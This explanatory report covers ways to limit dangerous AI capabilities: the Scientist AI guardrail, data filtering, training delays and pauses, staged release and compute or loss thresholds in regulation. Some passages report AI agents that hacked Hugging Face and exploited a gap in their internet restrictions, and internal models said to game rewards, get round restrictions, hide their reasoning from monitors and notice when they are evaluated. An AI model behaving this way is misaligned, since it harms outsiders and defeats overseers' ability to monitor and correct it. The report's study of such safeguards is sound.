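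1. The developers separate observations from claims. A web page saying that a drug works becomes "this author wrote that the drug works". The model has to explain why the author wrote it, and one possible explanation is that the drug does work. It can therefore learn from people without learning to imitate them.
2. They train a predictor to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given all the data. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers, so it gets no direct push towards answers that steer events.
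3. Separate code, which people can inspect, decides what to do with each answer. It first uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the chance of a specified harm, compared with staying silent. If the increase is too large, the system withholds the answer.

The safety argument is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and very few possible predictors make exactly those errors. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among those with any given level of training error, and let *C* be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most *C* × *R*. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

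Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice, and that experiments could show *R* to be large but couldn't by themselves show it to be small. In their example, a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If each mistake had a 1 per cent chance and the mistakes were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, which matters because a single blind spot about one kind of manipulation could cause thousands of these mistakes.

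The design gives up reinforcement learning aimed at results in the world, and the predictor can't carry out tasks by itself. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that most attempts at safety by design depart significantly from the standard way of building leading models. A company that switched would therefore take a large commercial risk. The safety argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists such agents among its current research directions.

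So far, Scientist AI is mostly theory. The 2026 paper specifies what the step that separates observations from claims must achieve, but gives no finished method for it. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 LawZero had about 40 staff and hadn't settled on a final product. Its immediate aim was a guardrail that other companies could attach to their existing models. NVIDIA donated computing power that month to help LawZero train and test the main components at scale.

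### Defensive technologies

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, favours speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), he suggests better vaccines and air filtering against pandemics, software provably free of certain flaws, and tools that help people judge what is true. He prefers defences that don't depend on a powerful central authority, because such an authority could abuse its position.

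This is a way of choosing projects, not a design for an AI system, and it does not limit dangerous capabilities. It works only where defence can beat attack, and Barnett and Scher doubt that it can for biological weapons. Progress by 2026 was uneven. Vaccines and encryption are old and widely used, but few organisations can afford to prove that their software is correct. AI that writes computer-checked proofs, such as LEAP, might lower that cost.

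Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes a similar strategy but focuses more narrowly on AI and threats to humanity's survival. Forethought considers it more promising than slowing dangerous technologies. Anyone can start a useful project without first persuading everyone else, and most people welcome useful tools. Attempts to slow technology make opponents and can fail as soon as another developer or investor steps in. These are good reasons to start with defences, but they may not be ready in time.

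### When defence needs the same abilities

Developers may have to build a dangerous capability to get the defence it provides. A model that can find flaws in its owner's software can also find them in other people's, and a model that predicts which mutations would let a virus evade a vaccine could help someone design such a virus.

Scientist AI has this problem too. A guardrail has to understand an agent's plan to judge whether it is dangerous. Bengio says a guardrail should be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, and he hopes donors, governments or AI companies will pay to train one at frontier scale, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. A limit based on training compute would stop the guardrail along with the agents. If regulators made an exception for it, its developer would have a very capable model that someone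 might later turn into an agent.

Nielsen argues that the word "defensive" is ambiguous, and gives other examples besides missile shields. A country may keep nuclear weapons to deter an attack, but they can still destroy another country. Brain implants might help people keep up with AI, or they might let companies and governments influence what people think. Even a vaccine can help an attacker, who could vaccinate their own side before releasing a disease. Nielsen found that well-informed people often thought it obvious whether a technology was defensive, but disagreed about the answer.

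He recommends repeated assessments by independent people with different backgrounds. A funder could pay in stages and commission a new assessment before each payment. Assessing a specific user and form of access would help, since the same hacking model is safer with a company that maintains software than with the public.

A permitted project can also speed up restricted work. Nielsen has argued that some AI safety research plausibly brought superintelligence closer. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed three uses for Scientist AI, including helping to build superintelligent AI more safely. That would be automated AI research, the capability Forethought most wants to limit. The Thomson Reuters model reportedly also improved at tasks its developers had not targeted, so its training methods might count as a core advance even though the product is for professionals such as lawyers.

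The objection is strongest for biology and hacking, where developers can't safely assume that a defensive project is harmless. It is much weaker for forecasting or negotiation, where an opponent with the same tool does little harm.

### Comparing an application with the time it costs

Forethought suggests comparing the benefit of having an application earlier with the benefit of the extra preparation time gained by not building it. A negotiation tool would probably have a tiny effect on AI timelines. It could shorten them by attracting investment to AI or lengthen them by drawing talented people away from frontier work. An application that automates research in one field could have a larger effect if its methods carry over to AI research.

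In the invented estimate for project C, a year of preparation lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points, or about 0.025 points a month. Suppose a forecasting tool would lower the risk by 0.05 points but bring dangerous AI closer. The tool is worth building if it shortens preparation by less than two months. If it shortens preparation by three months, the lost time adds 0.075 points of risk, and the tool isn't worth building for safety reasons, though its other benefits might still justify it.

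The comparison should include only the difference the project makes. If a company would have built the same forecasting tool a year later, a grant provides only one extra year of forecasting. Cheaper AI may also soon make the work easy to copy. Forethought thinks a short head start can still be valuable at a critical time. It recommends projects the market neglects and work that will outlast current models, such as collecting good data.

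Nielsen's account of markets helps identify neglected projects. After three Comet airliners crashed in the aircraft's first year of service, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer jets, because passengers could see the danger. Markets are much worse at correcting harm that is delayed or falls on people who didn't buy the product. Hospitals have an obvious reason to pay for software that saves radiologists' time, but a tool that helps governments agree on a treaty has few buyers, even though millions of people might benefit. Public money would probably achieve more if spent on tools like the second.

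### Projects A and B

Project A belongs in the permitted group. It doesn't help society manage other AI systems, so it has no special claim to funds meant for that purpose, but there is no reason to hold it back. It should have almost no effect on AI timelines. If a government wants to help, it could pay for a trial in hospitals with different scanners or less experienced radiologists, where the Swedish results might not apply.

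Project B doesn't fit neatly into any group. Vaccine design is worth encouraging, most protein research is worth permitting, and a limit should prevent pathogen design, but one model may do all three. A government could reward the vaccine rather than the model, for example by promising to buy a vaccine against a particular family of viruses if the company develops one that works. The company could then profit from B without selling access to it.

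B's effect on AI timelines matters much less than its effect on pathogens. Building B might even delay frontier work slightly if the same company had to choose between B and C. The company should still reassess B before connecting it to a general model.

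## At which stage to hold a capability back

A company that uses an AI model to develop a vaccine but doesn't sell access to the model has built a capability and withheld it at release. It could have held the capability back earlier, by leaving data on dangerous viruses out of the model's training or by never training the model. Holding back early usually prevents more kinds of harm, but it tends to give up more of the benefits and is harder for outsiders to check.

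### Before training

If a model hasn't been built, nobody can steal it, misuse it or use it to develop its successor. No limit imposed after it is built rules out all three.

In the clearest case, Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary.

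According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company used the time to move dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is now moving more than 100 others. It also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Doing this security work before training makes sense because a thief can copy a model's weights as soon as they exist.

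Anthropic can still improve its existing models during the delay. UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that research and development continue on a smaller scale. Any better training method staff find in those six weeks can go into the delayed run, so the model may be more capable than the one planned for November. Delaying the model by six weeks therefore probably delays any particular level of capability by less than that.

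Delaying pretraining also delays all capabilities together, including help with medicine and teaching as well as help with hacking. Under the break-even rule, a six-week delay of an AI that would have ended all deaths has to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.09 percentage points, or 0.17 points if there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival cancels the gain.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, which suggests that investors weren't worried. However, *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that some funds had to buy the stock because it was joining a set of global indexes that evening.

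Nobody knows yet whether the delay will make the model safer, because the run hasn't started. There is some evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had put off a pretraining run by more than a month. Even the hostile *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that something was rescheduled, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

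### In the training data

At an early stage, a developer can try to keep a model from learning one dangerous subject, while still training it on others, by leaving hazardous material out of the training data.

Evo 2, a model from the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners, is the closest real equivalent of project B. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. The larger version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per letter, training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an eighth of what B would need. The developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants, out of the training data. As they had hoped, the model was poor at predicting the sequences of these viruses and the effects of mutations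 in them. They then published the weights.

Anyone with the weights can try to put the missing knowledge back. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* by fine-tuning Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect people. The model got better at predicting viral sequences it hadn't seen. It could also pick out variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape the immune system, though that virus was not among the 110. It scored 0.6 on this test, which means it would correctly rank a pair of one escape variant and one ordinary variant 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. So the fine-tuning restored some of the ability, but not much on this measure.

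Filtering has worked better in language models. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. They used a list of keywords to find documents that might concern biological threats, and a program then selected which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing required and did not visibly harm unrelated abilities.

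The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information in its prompt, so an agent with a search engine might look up the information it lacks.

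Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) reports a smaller effect from filtering, which lowered a model's score on questions about weapons of mass destruction from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so filtering cut the model's margin over chance by a third.

Evo 2 may have been easier to retrain because viral genomes are short, public and already in the form the model reads. Someone retraining a language model has to collect scattered text and teach the model a whole subject. This explanation is only a guess, and the experiments measured different things. The *Deep Ignorance* result also may not hold for frontier models, which are far larger and might work out missing facts from ordinary biology.

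Filtering training data suits subjects that depend on specific knowledge few other tasks need. It wouldn't work well for hacking or AI research, because the developer would have to remove much of the programming and mathematics that make a general model useful. Even in biology, a filter that removes text about human viruses also removes information a vaccine designer wants. If the developer later finds that the filter missed something important, the only thorough remedy is to retrain the model.

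### During training

A developer can also stop a training run that has already started. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training after its models had hacked Hugging Face, as ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported. In September, after further security breaches, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. One agent, on a training task that involved searching for information, exploited a gap in its internet restrictions to reach a public chatbot service, and users' images leaked. OpenAI says the September pause seriously hurt its competitive position. It is unclear whether the pause has ended.

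Pausing a training run lets the developer respond to something the model has done rather than to a forecast. The developer can fix the training environment and resume from a saved copy of the model, so it needn't lose the work already done. But the pause comes too late to prevent the incident that prompted it. A model that practises tasks on a computer can hurt outsiders before anyone has decided to use it, so it isn't safe to wait during training to see whether a problem appears.

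### Before internal use

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for this stage. Amodei proposes a law that would require companies to assess the risks of a frontier model before they train it or use it internally, and to let outsiders test it. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies. Regulators could block a model that reached a given level of capability without matching improvements in safety. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, the loop in which each AI system builds a more capable successor.

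Amodei opposes a general pause because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks companies can do this safely or how he would find out if he were wrong.

Under the proposed speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable frontier model before using it for research aimed at improving future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to the proposal. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself, which Amodei says it may lengthen. The wait doesn't apply to safety, security or alignment work once the company has cleared the model for internal use.

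This limit is more precise than a pretraining delay because it restricts the use of AI that Forethought fears most without restricting safety research. Customers also don't have to wait for the model unless the company chooses to withhold it from them too.

The effect of the wait depends on how fast the feedback loop is running. In the earlier example of an invented company, the first generation takes 12 months, each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, and the work per generation stays the same. During each wait, the staff keep using the previous model, so research runs at two-thirds of the speed the new model would allow, and they lose only a third of the waiting time.

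| Wait after each new model | Delay to the fifth generation | Generations finished by month 36 |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | No limit, in theory |
| 14 days | 19 days | 8 |
| 60 days | 80 days | 5 |
| 90 days | 120 days | 5 |

At first, even a 90-day wait makes little difference. It matters much more once a generation takes only a few months, which is when people have the least time to react. If research gets harder fast enough to stop the loop, the wait delays each generation by only a few weeks. So a company or government that doesn't know whether progress will run away gives up fairly little by requiring the wait.

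But a fixed wait can't contain a runaway loop forever. After the fifth generation, this company could use an older model to build the sixth in about ten weeks, before the 90 days were up. It would then have two new models waiting at once, and the next generations would come even faster. At that point, the wait would have to get longer, or the limit would have to apply to training as well.

The exemption for safety work is another weakness. Mathur reports that Anthropic is improving its reinforcement-learning environments and pretraining data to make its models better aligned, and such work could easily make them more capable too. *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides which work counts as safety, and that nobody outside the company checks the 14 days or publishes a log of what the new model did.

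The usefulness of a wait also depends on the work done during it. Fourteen days may be enough to run standard tests, but probably not to investigate a surprising result and retrain the model. UA.News reports that Anthropic has separately postponed full internal use of one frontier model for more testing and stronger monitoring. That seems a better design, since the delay ends when the work is finished. It could be combined with a minimum wait, so that staff in a hurry can't declare the work finished too early.

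### Keeping a model inside the company

Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI want their companies to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between AI's power and people's control over it was widening dangerously fast. According to Daily Sabah's summary of the report, employees disagreed about this restriction, and even about whether to continue training new models. Some thought they could fix the problems.

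They worried mainly that reinforcement learning can teach a model to game its rewards and get round restrictions, and that the most advanced internal models reportedly hide their reasoning or give explanations designed to satisfy human monitors. Both problems come from the model's own behaviour, so they arise wherever it is running. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and the company added that it may slow or hold back releases even when this is costly. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

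Anthropic's reply is right about the risks, though Anthropic sells models and so has an interest in making this argument. Using a model only internally keeps it away from malicious customers. But the company can still use the model to build its successor, someone can still steal the weights, and an agent can still break out of a test. Business Today notes that the report linked unreleased models to major incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face.

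Anyone who worries mainly about automated AI research has reason to oppose internal-only use, because it allows the use they most want to limit and withholds the model from teachers and doctors. It could also give a few companies abilities that nobody else has or even knows about.

The public can still benefit from a model that a company keeps internal, because the company can publish what the model produces. Daily Sabah reports that a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, with the help of a Claude model that the company hasn't released. Other mathematicians can study the proof without using the model. For tutoring and software support, however, people need the model itself. According to Business Today, the companies are considering a compromise in which customers would get access only through business, scientific and mathematical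 applications.

### GPT-2 and staged release

The best-known early case of withholding a model at release is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news and spam, so the company published a version with 124 million parameters and held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter model. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

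In August, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full model, which they estimated cost about $50,000 to train. OpenAI's nine-month delay therefore kept models of that kind from the public for only six months.

By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019) reports a survey by Cornell University researchers in which people rated the credibility of the model's text out of ten. The full model scored 6.91, the next largest 6.72 and the one below that 6.07. The last increase in size had made little difference to credibility, and it was useful to know this before publishing the full model.

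GPT-2 is weak evidence that warnings about AI are hype, though some people treat it as proof. Delaying the release sacrificed little, and nobody could have known beforehand how much harm the model would do. Since there was little harm to prevent, the case is also weak evidence that staged release prevents harm. It does show that withholding a model may gain little time when a copy costs $50,000. A copy of a frontier model costs far more, so withholding one should delay others for longer, unless someone steals the weights.

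### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is a better guide to current decisions because the capability was clearly dangerous. In April 2026 the company announced the model but withheld it from the public, citing a large increase in its ability to hack. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their own software first.

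This is how a delay for the benefit of defenders should work, but the head start lasts only until other models catch up. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, which gives a rough idea of the head start. If the trend continued, other models would have reached the same level by about November, so organisations that joined in April would have had at most seven months to repair their software before the ability became common. The head start may have been shorter for finding flaws, where Epoch AI was less sure of a gain.

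Access was also less limited than Anthropic intended. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. Each additional partner makes unauthorised access more likely, but a very small programme leaves out organisations that need help, such as hospitals with old software. No public evidence shows how many attacks the delay prevented.

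On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, so customers could get the full model's help with most work but not with requests that looked dangerous. In effect, the company now withheld one capability instead of the whole model.

This kind of release can keep most of the benefits, but it depends on software that recognises dangerous requests. A request to find a flaw in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker, so a safeguard strict enough to stop attackers also gets in the way of honest security staff. Anthropic evidently found this hard. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company has recently paused the general release of new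 frontier models, and *Same Song, New Ticker* says the hold lasts until its misuse classifiers improve.

Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. The public waited only about two months after the announcement, which suggests that part of the delay happened before outsiders knew the model existed.

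Safeguards against misuse help much less when the concern is the model's own behaviour. A filter that looks for malicious requests won't catch an agent that is given an innocent request and then exceeds its instructions. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

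### Withholding research findings

Sometimes the danger comes from a result that a model has produced. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages, payments and passwords. *The New York Times* then reported that the National Security Agency, the US intelligence agency responsible for codes, had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

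The companies replied on 5 December with the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They announced no pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. It is too early to tell how well the restrictions and safeguards will work.

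Restricting the findings stops people from copying an attack, which may be only a few pages of mathematics, but another developer with a similar model could still discover it independently. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser favours careful disclosure and opposes slowing the research.

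Secrecy also harms defenders. A software company can often fix a flaw in weeks, but replacing a widely used encryption method can take years because it is built into many devices. People can't start replacing it if they don't know it is weak. Meanwhile, an attacker can store encrypted messages and read them once there is a way to break the encryption. The usual compromise is to first tell the people who can repair the system and publish the details later. That is sensible here too, as long as someone sets a publication date.

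The same choice comes up with training methods. A published method such as GRPO can improve every developer's models, so keeping a core advance secret may slow the field more than withholding one product. Mathur reports that Anthropic is moving more of its research into secure environments to protect its algorithms. The secrecy slows competitors and possibly the frontier, but Anthropic can still use the methods itself.

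### Comparing the stages

| Stage | What the limit prevents | What it leaves open | Main cost | Case and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Theft, misuse and internal use of the new model | Progress with existing models and better methods | Delays every benefit of the model | Anthropic's six-week delay; the run hasn't started |
| Training data | Knowledge of a chosen subject | Fine-tuning and looking things up | Loses good uses of the same knowledge | Evo 2; fine-tuning restored some of the ability |
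| During training | Further incidents in the run | Harm already done | Lost time and idle chips | OpenAI's pauses; unclear whether the September one has ended |
| Before use in AI research | The new model speeding up work on its successor | Theft, other internal uses and older models | Slower research | Anthropic's 14-day wait; no results yet |
| Internal use only | Misuse by customers | AI research, theft and escaping agents | The public can't use the model | Under debate at both companies |
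| Limited access | Most public misuse | Leaks and everything inside the company | Excludes many legitimate users | Mythos Preview; general release of a similar model in June |
| Findings | Copying of a known attack | Independent discovery | Slower repairs | Cryptography; too early to tell |

If the company in project B wants the model to help develop better enzymes or crops, it can leave out data on viruses that infect people and lose very little. If it wants vaccines, a filter would remove the knowledge it needs, so limited access is the better choice.

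The company could also do both by training B without these viruses and offering that version as a service, then training a second version on selected viruses for vetted laboratories only. The Evo 2 experiment suggests that later training can restore at least some of the missing ability, and the company could use far more data and computing power than the experimenters did. It shouldn't publish the weights of either version, because an outsider could then do the same later training.

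For project C, filtering out knowledge of pathogens is probably worth the small downside, but it would not reduce the danger from AI research. Making C wait before it can work on its successor suits that danger much better. In the invented estimate for C, a year of preparation lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points. At the same rate, 90 days would lower it by about 0.07 points and 14 days by about 0.01. Anthropic's present wait is therefore a useful trial of the method, but too short to reduce the risk much by itself.

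During the wait, the company could sell C as a service under terms that rule out frontier AI research, and give software maintainers first access to its hacking skills. This reverses the company's original plan, in which its own researchers would have used C before any customer. The new plan would work only if the company could keep the weights secure. If it can't, it should delay the training run, because every later limit depends on the company controlling the model.

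## How to write a limit that can be measured

A 90-day wait for project C works only if people can tell which new models have to wait. A rule about "dangerous frontier models" would leave that open to argument, so people who write limits usually choose something to measure. The main options are training compute, prediction loss, a combined benchmark index, tests for a named capability, and the developer's purpose.

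| Basis of the limit | What someone has to find out | When they can know | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | How many operations the training takes | Before training | Better methods reach the same ability with less |
| Prediction loss | How well the model predicts text | During pretraining | It misses gains from later training |
| Combined index | How the model scores across many benchmarks | After training | The capability already exists, and the score is imprecise |
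| Named capability | Whether the model can do one dangerous thing | After training, or at pauses during it | Nobody tests for the capability that matters |
| Purpose | What the developer is trying to build | Before training | Intentions are hard to prove, and capabilities can appear by accident |

### Counting operations

Training compute is the easiest of these to put in a rule, because a developer can work it out before starting. A good estimate for most large language models is

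compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more operations per parameter to work out how to adjust the weights.

Project B has 2 × 10¹¹ parameters and trains on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens, so it needs 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Project C has 5 × 10¹¹ active parameters and trains on 2 × 10¹³ tokens, so it needs 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP based on compute alone would cover the biology model, which can't hold a conversation. Raising the limit to 10²⁶ would exempt the biology model, but it would also exempt the general model that the company wants to use for AI research.

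A rule that uses this estimate has to specify what to count. "Active" parameters are the ones a model uses for any given token, and many large models use only a fraction of their total. If C had 4 × 10¹² parameters in all and an official used that number by mistake, the estimate would be eight times too high. The formula covers only pretraining, so if the company used another 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning, C's total would reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

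Outsiders can roughly check a compute figure against the hardware. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training C keeps 20,000 chips busy for about 87 days. A company that claimed to have used much less compute would struggle to explain its bill for that many chips.

### Thresholds in current and proposed rules

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, but only for general-purpose models, meaning models that display significant generality and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. As a rough guide, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Project B is well over the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, but it generates only biological sequences, so the rule probably doesn't cover it. The rule does cover project C.

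The generality condition exempts B from the duties meant for general models, which seems right, but then nobody has checked whether B helps people design pathogens. The Act also lets a company with a model above the threshold argue that it lacks the high-impact capabilities the law targets, and lets the Commission designate a general-purpose model below the threshold.

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's December post.

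There is no federal threshold yet, but one proposal, Senate bill S. 2938, would apply to AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Congress Docket, developers would have to take part in a government testing programme before deploying such a system, or pay at least $1 million a day. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

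Anthropic proposed a lower threshold in June 2026. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that its federal framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The financial condition protects small companies, but it doesn't measure what a model can do. A start-up that earns $400 million from AI and spends $900 million a year on AI research could train project C without being covered.

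The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, published in November 2025, is much stricter. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³, and require monitoring of runs above 10²². The body running the treaty could make exceptions for fields such as medical technology and self-driving cars. It is the only one of these rules that bans training runs outright because of their size. The others require companies to take steps such as publishing safety plans or accepting testing, although Anthropic's framework would also let an agency block a dangerous model.

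| Rule | Line (FLOP) | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵, general-purpose models only | Probably outside | Covered |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Outside | Outside, unless later training takes it past 10²⁶ |
| Senate bill S. 2938 | 10²⁶ | Outside | Outside at 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Anthropic's federal proposal | 10²⁵, large developers only | Covered if the developer is large | Covered if the developer is large |
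| Draft treaty | 10²⁴ | Banned without an exception | Banned without an exception |

Project A, at 10²⁰ FLOP, is a hundred times too small even for the treaty's monitoring.

### Why a compute line gets weaker

If better methods made training six times as efficient every year, a level of ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP to reach would take 10²⁵/6², or about 2.8 × 10²³, two years later. A model as capable as C would need 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and about 1.7 × 10²⁴ after two. Even the draft treaty's ban would no longer cover such a model after about two years and three months, which helps to explain why the treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training.

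The 10²⁶ thresholds may already be too high. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that many took far less. Kaplan thinks a company could set no limit on the speed of its research and still stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶.

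Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note by Mollick quoted in Willison (2025). Later models became far more capable, but most did not cross the 10²⁶ threshold.

Part of the reason is that pretraining is no longer the only way to improve a model. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers were assuming that scaling up pretraining is the path to more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to reasoning.

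Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A limit on a company's total research compute would therefore be harder to evade than a limit on one training run. But it would also restrict medical or safety research on the same chips, and the company could keep disputing which work counts.

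Legislators could instead lower the compute threshold every year. Anthropic proposes an annual review and wants to eventually base the threshold on capabilities instead of compute. Under S. 2938, changing the threshold requires both a new rule and a vote in Congress. If that takes two years, the threshold will be 36 times too high by the time it changes. But each reduction also covers more of the ordinary models that pose no special danger.

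Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (October 2024) defends compute as a filter for deciding which models to test. Regulators would test every model above a compute threshold for dangerous capabilities and restrict only those found to have them. Without a filter, they would have to test every new model, which would be ruinous for start-ups and mostly a waste of time. Other filters, such as the number of users, work only after release.

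This defence works well for a line that triggers a test but poorly for one that decides whether a company may train a model, as the example of project B shows. Even a line that only triggers a test has to be low enough to catch the models that matter, and the 10²⁶ lines apparently aren't.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit prediction loss

Pachocki's essay for OpenAI proposes a limit based on log-perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts. Companies would agree on a level that none of them would go below until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, and would then agree on the next limit. A company couldn't get around such a limit by using a more efficient method, because the limit applies to how well the model predicts, regardless of how much computing that took.

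OpenAI's scores have fallen from about 0.99 to 0.91 to 0.76, and Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, a model in that range would give the right token a typical probability of about 50 per cent, up from 47 per cent at 0.76. This change looks small, as the earlier ones did.

OpenAI may be close to this window. 机器之心 gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. Another drop of the same size would bring the figure to about 0.70.

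A company could go further only after reaching a concrete milestone in monitoring. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects today's main forms of alignment auditing to get less reliable as models improve, partly because models increasingly notice when someone is evaluating them. The milestone would also need a number, such as the share of planted sabotage attempts that a new monitor has to catch. Otherwise a company in a hurry could decide its latest monitor was good enough.

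Pachocki admits that the proposal has several gaps. For example, prediction loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about, so a regulator can't infer from a score what the model might do.

The lowest possible loss is also unknown, because some of what comes next in any text is unpredictable. Suppose a company lowers its model's loss from 0.76 to 0.70. It has removed about 13 per cent of the removable loss if the minimum is 0.30, but about 38 per cent if the minimum is 0.60. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence near the minimum, so evenly spaced limits would not correspond to equal increases in risk.

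Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because companies use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.00. Both have a total loss of 200, so they predict the passage equally well, but the second looks worse per token. Dividing the total by the number of bytes gives both models the same loss, 0.20 per byte.

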